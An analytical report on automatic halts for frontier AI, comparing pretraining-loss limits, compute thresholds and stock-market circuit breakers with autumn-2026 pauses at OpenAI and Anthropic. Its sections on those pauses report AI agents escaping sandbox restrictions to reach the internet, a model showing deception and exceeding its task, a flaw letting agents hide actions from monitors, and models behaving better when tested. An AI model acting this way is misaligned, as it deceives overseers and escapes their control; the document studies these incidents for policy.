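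To measure it, testers run the model on text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is

*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, its loss in natural logarithms is (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 3, or 1.07. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, here 2.9, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between. Loss and log-perplexity are therefore the same quantity.

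This measurement avoids several sources of error in capability tests, because there is no scaffold to choose and no token budget to run out. Developers can also measure perplexity on scientific or technical text throughout training, before ordinary benchmarks are usable, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own software. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, lists the abilities he associated with each level:

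| Model | Loss | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47% over this range. An unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of the exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan.

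Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, perhaps a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

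The proposal outlines all four parts of a halt, including a rule for resuming, but so far it has no numerical limit and no test for the milestone. Several OpenAI employees said at the time that it was not yet a specific plan. Commenting on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe.

Pachocki's main evidence is OpenAI's experience. Soon after its staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

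This is weak evidence for any particular limit because Pachocki matched abilities to losses after he had seen both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 does come in advance, but almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it. A proper test would require naming the abilities beforehand and specifying what would count against the forecast.

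Researchers have had more success predicting ordinary test scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that a simple formula describes how accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises with the training budget. That supports a link between the scale of training and ability, but it isn't evidence about whether greater ability leads to more harm.

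Equal falls in loss may not be equally important either. Some text is impossible to predict, so loss has a floor above zero, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

### How much warning the curve gives

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

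Pachocki's window is 0.02 wide. At the old pace, OpenAI's models would take 0.02 ÷ 0.022 = 0.91 years to cross it, or about eleven months. At the new pace they would take 0.02 ÷ 0.156 = 0.13 years, or about seven weeks.

Seven weeks is less time than good evidence has taken so far. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, AISI took five months to develop its Zero Energy cyber range, and Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial nearly eight months after its first session. To finish a review before loss reached 0.70, developers would have to start it at a higher loss, just as engineers set a reactor trip early to allow for the time the control rods take to insert.

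| Length of review | Loss at which to start, at 0.022 a year | Loss at which to start, at 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| 5 months | 0.709 | 0.765 |
| 8 months | 0.715 | 0.804 |

OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, would have triggered all three of these reviews at the new pace, but none yet at the old pace. Developers could avoid this race by stopping at the limit until the review finishes, but competitors outside the agreement would gain more ground during the wait if progress were fast.

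Loss also falls in jumps from one large training run to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and the unreleased model's loss is 0.029 lower. That drop is larger than the window from 0.70 to 0.68, so a single new model could skip the window entirely. To be useful, a limit would have to apply during training or to a forecast of the model's final loss. Such forecasts are practical, since developers routinely predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones.

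The faster pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep slope shows a company catching up, and extrapolating it would start reviews too early. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out text is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

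Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in reply, show a less obvious break. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, the best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 0.237, a pace of about 0.022 a year. Anthropic's best unreleased model had reached 0.225, which would make the pace about 0.043 a year, but that compares an unreleased model with a released one. A rule based on the slope would have to specify which models count.

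### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't reflect RL. Kaplan compares the losses OpenAI published with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
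|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on elicitation, so a bad prompt can't distort it, but it also leaves out everything that later training adds. Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness, which largely cancels the advantage. Later training gave o3 a 22-point gain over GPT-4o at almost the same loss. In November, METR also found no acceleration in capability scores to match the acceleration in OpenAI's loss, so past models don't provide a stable rate for converting loss into capability scores.

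Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Updates to a model normally get smaller towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and a developer could change that schedule. It could also train the model partly on a different objective, or let the test text differ more in format from the training text. The finished model might be just as good after RL, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Making a capability score look worse is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

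A developer could delay reaching a limit by raising its model's measured loss by only 0.02. The delay would be about seven weeks at the faster of METR's two slopes, or eleven months at the slower one. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because a limit would give engineers choosing between two equally good training methods a reason to prefer the one with the higher loss.

How serious this is depends partly on whether other measures are harder to game. Stein-Perlman thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. David Manheim agreed that a developer could trivially do this by sabotaging its results on a particular dataset, but he thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. Outside evaluators could prevent some of the tricks by choosing the test text and running the measurement themselves, but they would find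 it much harder to tell whether a developer had chosen an unusual training schedule to get around the limit.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more RL, which Kaplan considers riskier. They could take a smaller model and train it much more intensively in the second stage, or even move some next-token prediction into that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can amplify that behaviour. Kaplan links some recent incidents to flawed environments.

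Kaplan also offers evidence that stronger pretraining reduces misaligned behaviour. Anthropic gave four models the same later training and scored their misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Four models from one company are also too few to show that lower loss caused the improvement.

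However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. This is probably the closest thing to a harm model for pretraining loss, since it links loss to a way that oversight could fail. But researchers have tested only the link between loss and monitorability. They don't know at what loss monitors would start to miss serious misbehaviour, or how often such a miss would lead to harm. Kaplan accepts the concern but replies that the models used as monitors can improve at the same time, and thinks that restricting pretraining alone would be the greater risk.

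Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research. Evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Developers might also wait some days after training a new model before using it for capabilities research, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested.

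Several measures could compensate for one another's weaknesses, but an automatic halt would also need a rule for combining them. Suppose three independent measures each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 30% chance of missing a real danger. If any one of them can trigger a halt, the chance of a false halt rises to 27% and the chance of missing a real danger falls to about 3%. If all three must agree, the chance of a false halt falls to 0.1%, but the chance of missing a real danger rises to 66%. Someone would have to choose between these rules by weighing the harm from a needless halt against the harm from a missed danger.

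Better measures of finished models would still leave another gap. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's point that developers could spend a pause in pretraining finding better ways to train, and might then pass several levels at once when the pause ended. For this reason, Stein-Perlman objects to limits on model capability in general, and would rather limit compute or delay the use of new models.

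### Loss as a common yardstick

A shared limit also requires losses that are comparable between companies, and the published ones are not. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, although both are leading models. David Manheim explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word. Shorter tokens are easier to predict on average, which lowers the loss per token, so Anthropic would look much closer to a single limit than OpenAI would.

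Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 76. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.38. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models the same figure. OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that such an adjustment would not be hard, but he thought that people proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting.

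The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, since some text is easier to predict. An outside body could keep a test set secret. Unlike with most benchmarks, companies would have an incentive not to train on the test set, because a model that had seen it in training would have a lower loss and reach the limit sooner.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz argues for using loss despite its defects. Mowshowitz thinks it covers at most half of the picture but is a plausible measure of one kind of progress, and wants every leading developer to publish its figures. The figures would not need to be comparable between companies at first, because a trend within one company's models is already informative. Cotra called perplexity a natural quantity to build limits around. Another METR employee, speaking personally,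 doubted that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute, since a large part of recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

These are good reasons to publish and monitor loss. They would also support using loss to trigger an inspection, which could correct for RL and check for gaming. An automatic halt would have to rely on the loss figure alone, even in cases like GPT-4.5 and o3, where it ranked the models in the wrong order.

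### Thresholds on training compute

Laws use training compute to pick out models that deserve closer attention. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), laws of this type in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Crossing the threshold therefore brings legal duties but does not in itself stop development.

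Compute is a convenient filter because developers plan it before training starts and can count it without testing the model. The filter can be fairly crude, since including a harmless model just means some extra paperwork for the developer, and later assessments are supposed to identify the dangerous models it includes. But those assessments won't catch a dangerous model that the filter excludes.

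Anthropic has now provided evidence that this could happen. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and some used far fewer. Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. Compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments and other work outside the final training run.

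Better training methods make a fixed compute threshold less strict over time. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need 10²⁶ in 2025 and about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The compute needed would fall from well above the threshold to well below it in two years. The limits on reactor cladding also became outdated as fuel changed, but that took decades.

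Which Claude models a law leaves out depends on what compute the law counts, so Kaplan's statement alone is not enough to identify them. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for RL and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ without the data generation and 1.2 × 10²⁶ with it, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold. A law might also count the compute used to train an earlier model that the developer built on.

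In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that reliance on it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

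David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the richest companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he described it as about 100 times below the compute associated with leading models, but it is less than ten times below the compute used for most of the 2026 Claude models. If crossing the threshold only meant filing reports, exempting companies with low revenue would remove much of the cost to smaller developers. If crossing it meant a halt, a threshold this low would also stop large companies' models that were years behind the frontier, while a developer with better methods might still build a more dangerous model below it.

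## Halts made without a harm model: stock exchanges and AI companies

Premise 4 of the argument against automatic AI halts is that only a validated harm model can justify such a halt. American stock exchanges seem to be a counterexample. They automatically stop all share trading when prices fall by a set amount, and nobody derived that amount from a model of the damage a crash does. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed some of their work without a harm model, but people made those decisions case by case.

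### Trading halts in the United States

The S&P 500 is an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. If it falls 7% below the previous day's close, every US stock exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. In the last 35 minutes of the trading day, only the 20% level applies. The halts are automatic, and trading can resume without anyone showing that the danger has passed.

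The rule dates from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. Orders arrived faster than the exchanges could handle them, and traders worried about whether the firms they dealt with could still pay. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady recommended that markets plan and coordinate trading halts in advance, to give people time to check credit, assess the situation and find buyers. The exchanges introduced the first version in 1988 and have revised it several times.

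| Year | Falls that stopped trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then about 12% and 19%) | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, rest of the day |
| 2013 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The early levels for halting trading were fixed numbers of points, so they became stricter as share prices rose. On October 27, 1997, when 350 points was only about 4.5% of the Dow, the index fell that far and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. It recovered more than half of the loss by the following evening. The exchanges switched to percentages six months later. A fixed limit on training compute has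 the opposite problem, because it becomes less strict as training methods improve.

The 1998 levels were too high to halt trading during the sharp falls of 2008 and 2010. The S&P 500 closed at least 7% down on four days in late 2008. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The exchanges then proposed the present levels, and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approved them in 2012.

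Price records helped somewhat in choosing these numbers, since they show how often prices fall 7% and therefore roughly how often trading will halt. They don't show how much harm a halt at 7% prevents, or whether a halt at 6% or 8% would prevent more.

The present levels first triggered halts in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7% level on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, once as soon as the market opened, but never reached the 13% level. On the first three of those days it closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%, lower than when trading stopped, so the halts didn't end the falls. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm, and recommended keeping the levels. But the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and nobody can say how those days would have gone without it.

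### Rushing to sell before a halt

A halt can also encourage the selling it is supposed to interrupt, a problem economists call the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, which pushes prices down towards the level that triggers the halt.

China's 2016 rule is the best-known example. From 1 January, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on the 7th, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. It denied that the rule was the main reason for the falls, but said that there had been a magnet effect and the rule was doing more harm than good.

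Suppose trading has just resumed after the 5% halt. A trader thinks there is a 50% chance that the market will close for the day, and that being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost 4% on average. The trader would then accept a price up to 2% lower to sell at once. If enough traders reason this way, prices fall by about 2%, enough to reach the 7% level. Under the American rule, the first and second levels are 6 percentage points apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes. The Chinese levels were also low for a market where prices had fallen more than 5% in a day several times the previous summer.

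Other evidence on the magnet effect is mixed. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which the approach of a halt lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the limit. Taiwan limits how far each share's price can move in a day, and *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and colleagues, 2003) found that prices there rose faster as they neared the upper limit. It found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash. The American working group saw little sign of a magnet effect in March 2020.

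AI developers could respond similarly to an announced limit, for example by starting a large training run early. How strongly they responded would presumably depend, as it does for traders, on the halt's likely length.

### Why a conventional number works for an exchange

The 7% level is a convention, and the exchanges can defend it as one because the rest of the rule is easy to apply. The index is public and exact to a hundredth of a point, so nobody disputes whether it has fallen 7%. The reading also doesn't depend on the skill of the person taking it, whereas a better scaffold can raise an AI model's test score by many points.

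A needless halt also does little harm. Fifteen minutes is less than 4% of a trading day, and the four halts of March 2020 took up one hour in total. Some people lose money because they can't trade during a halt, but the listed companies carry on as normal. Trading then restarts automatically. If the exchanges first had to prove that prices would not fall again, a halt could last for weeks.

Because halts cost little, the exchanges could also learn from experience. They set the trigger level too low in 1997 and too high in 1998, and could correct both mistakes. Falling prices trigger the rule and are also part of what it is meant to control, so the exchanges don't need a chain of estimates like the one from a virology score to an attack.

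Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim. An automatic halt can be reasonable without a validated harm model if it is short, causes little disruption, and ends by itself. The AI halts of autumn 2026 were longer and were not automatic.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and the other about reporting what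 it had done.

These were alignment tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. No capability threshold was involved. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so a bad result is usually more convincing than a good one.

Jain's word "bar" suggests that OpenAI had some standard in mind beforehand. But the public explanation was a comparison with the previous model, and people at OpenAI judged the difference bad enough to cancel a release. The company could make this an automatic rule by refusing to release any model that does worse than its predecessor. Such a rule needs no harm model, but it must allow for chance. If two models behave equally well and the scores vary randomly, the newer one has a 50% chance of doing worse on any one test and a 75% chance of doing worse on at least one of two independent tests. With ten such tests,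 a false halt would be almost certain.

A margin would fix that but would let small declines accumulate. If each model may be up to 2 points worse than the last, five releases could produce a 10-point decline without breaking the rule. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to compare every model with the same reference model, and it would still have to decide whether the reference model was safe enough.

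The halt applied to one product, and customers could keep using the existing models. OpenAI didn't plan to resume the launch later and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI had announced a much broader halt three days before it confirmed the shelving. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then "decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to an incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). "Inference" means running a finished model.

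This was OpenAI's second training pause in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The first lasted two weeks and followed the attack on Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI based the September pause on an event rather than a score. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident proved the first assumption wrong. OpenAI's wording makes clear that extending the halt to other models was a new decision, but the company could have written a rule in advance to stop training all models of similar ability if any model reached the internet without permission. Two observers with the same records would usually agree on whether that had happened, without needing to know how capable the model was.

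A rule of this type takes effect only after something has gone wrong, as a count of deaths does in a clinical trial. The September incident was minor enough to serve as a warning, but the July one was a real attack on another company. The rule also depends on someone noticing the event. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, during a review that began after the July attack. METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this. An automatic halt that depended on those monitors could have missed the incidents it was meant to respond to.

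OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company described the test more loosely, saying training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause, although it did not disclose this until 23 October.

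The first condition is easy to check, because a known gap is either closed or open. The second has no natural end, since OpenAI did not say how much searching for new flaws would be enough. Finding flaws shows that the search is working, but also that there were more to find. The end of the first pause is a reason for caution, because an agent got past the improved controls about a month after OpenAI announced them on 18 August. The company expects to have to pause again as new problems emerge.

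### Anthropic's delay

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The extra time is for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models. Its existing models remain on sale.

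No threshold caused the delay. Anthropic had met its threshold for automating AI research three weeks earlier, but that threshold doesn't require a halt, and in February the company had dropped its commitment to pause. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei describing the decision as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Unlike OpenAI's pause, the delay has a provisional end date. But Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, and Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

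ABC News reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. By those figures, the delay could use up about half of a company's three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese one. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have moved the price.

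Amodei wants the law to work differently from his own company's decision. He proposes "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match, which again raises the problem of where to set the thresholds.

### Using time instead of a capability score

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow it down instead, and in particular to prevent AI models from designing their successors without human involvement. But AI has helped with AI research for years, in ways as ordinary as writing code to filter data. So he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency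 could extend the period.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on improving future models' capabilities, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls this a small first step.

A waiting period resembles a trading halt. Anyone with the company's records can count the days, and the restriction ends automatically, so nobody has to estimate how dangerous the model is or prove that it is safe. But the time is useful only if people learn something from it. METR's team needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which would fit into a waiting period of 90 days but not one of 60 or 14. Two weeks is enough for a round of automated tests and perhaps for some expert attempts to misuse the model.

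The rule still has to specify which models it covers, and whether a model "advances the frontier" is a judgement about capability. Suppose a model counts if it scores at least 5 points more than the best earlier one on some index, and a developer trains six models that each score 3 points more than the one before. None of them has to wait, although the last scores 18 points more than the model the developer started with. If the developer instead compared each model with the last one that waited, or with the starting model if none had waited yet, every second model would have to wait. Poor elicitation could also make a large gain look small.

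"Frontier" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the developer's own best model or the best in the world. Under the second meaning, a company in third place could immediately use a much better model for research, as long as its rivals were still ahead.

A developer could avoid measuring capability by applying the wait to every new model. It would then need to define "new", because training produces many intermediate versions and later rounds of training can continue for months. It would also have to decide how staff may use the model during the wait, because safety research done with it might also improve capabilities.

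These definitions don't have to be as precise as a threshold for stopping development. If the company delays a model unnecessarily, it loses two weeks of the model's help with research, and staff can use the previous model meanwhile. A rough capability score may be good enough, particularly if doubtful cases count as covered.

### Are these measures too weak?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much the measures would slow progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and used the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty:

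| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A wait can delay the later milestone by more than the length of the wait because each generation of models helps build the next, so the lost time accumulates. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. A rule that covered only large improvements would presumably cause less delay.

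By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, probably because Anthropic can keep improving its training methods during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay may still be worthwhile if it improves security.

Lifland welcomes both waiting periods, partly because companies need practice at slowing down, but considers them far too short. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so this would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. To pace development, Lifland would also rather limit the computing power companies devote to AI research than use Amodei's capability thresholds.

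They also differ over how far procedure can replace judgement. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training runs and releases through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. Lifland seems right about decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. The problem matters less for a waiting period, where the only disputes are about which models and kinds of work it covers.

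Other critics question the companies' motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei "has to" believe careful management can make the risks small, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to raise the industry's standards would be unjustified. Mowshowitz thinks the safety practices that Anthropic wants others to copy are "still woefully inadequate", and that its presence near the front also pushes competitors to go faster. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests.

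A few hours after Amodei's call for restraint, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks the idea of the head of one of the largest AI companies worrying about the pace of AI as if someone else were setting it.

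Slowing down alone puts a company at some disadvantage, and Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged this. A rule that bound everyone would remove much of that disadvantage and could help whichever company was ahead when the rule began. This self-interest is a reason not to let a company decide alone which of its models advance the frontier, though it doesn't make a waiting period a bad idea. Amodei's proposed legislation would also require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and the evaluators could check such decisions against internal records.

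## What the cases share and where they differ

Halts in older fields differ from those proposed or tried for AI mainly in whether the reading is reproducible, whether anyone has tested its link to harm, whether people know which way it errs, what the consequences of a false halt are, and whether there is a rule for resuming.

| Case | Reproducible reading? | Tested link to harm? | Known direction of error? | Cost of a false halt | Rule for resuming? |
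|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Yes, within a known error | Yes, as far as fuel damage | Largely, and the margin allows for it | Lost electricity | Yes, and the regulator must agree if the reactor passed a safety limit |
| Trial boundary for deaths | Yes, once late reports arrive | Not needed, because deaths are the harm | No, it can go either way | A useful treatment delayed or lost | No, people decide |
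| Stock exchange halt | Yes, exactly | No | No real error to allow for | Usually 15 minutes of trading | Yes, after a fixed time |
| Biological weapons tests | Scores yes, verdicts no | No | Mostly low, by an unknown amount | A delayed model, or only extra safeguards | No, the threshold brings safeguards |
| Cyberattack tests | Scores yes, verdicts no | Not yet | No, it can go either way | Delayed releases and security work | Partly, once safeguards are adequate |
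| Speed of AI research | Only roughly | No | No | Little, since the threshold brings closer monitoring | Not a halt |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, on the same text | Only to weaker monitoring | Partly, since it misses later training | Weeks or months of progress | Proposed, but with no test |
| Training compute | Yes, once the law defines it | No | Yes, it misses efficient models | Paperwork, under present laws | Not a halt |
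| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, if someone notices the breach | Partly, since a breach is itself a failure of control | Yes, it misses unseen breaches | About a week of training | Partly |

Only the reactor trip and the stock exchange halt are fully automatic, and each has an advantage that AI lacks. Engineers have tested the link between the reactor's measurements and the harm almost up to the point where the harm occurs. The exchange has no tested link, but a false halt costs little and ends by itself. If a capability score automatically stopped AI development, the link between the score and the harm would be untested and a false halt would be expensive. Neither case is therefore a precedent for such a halt, though two cases can't show that it would be a mistake.

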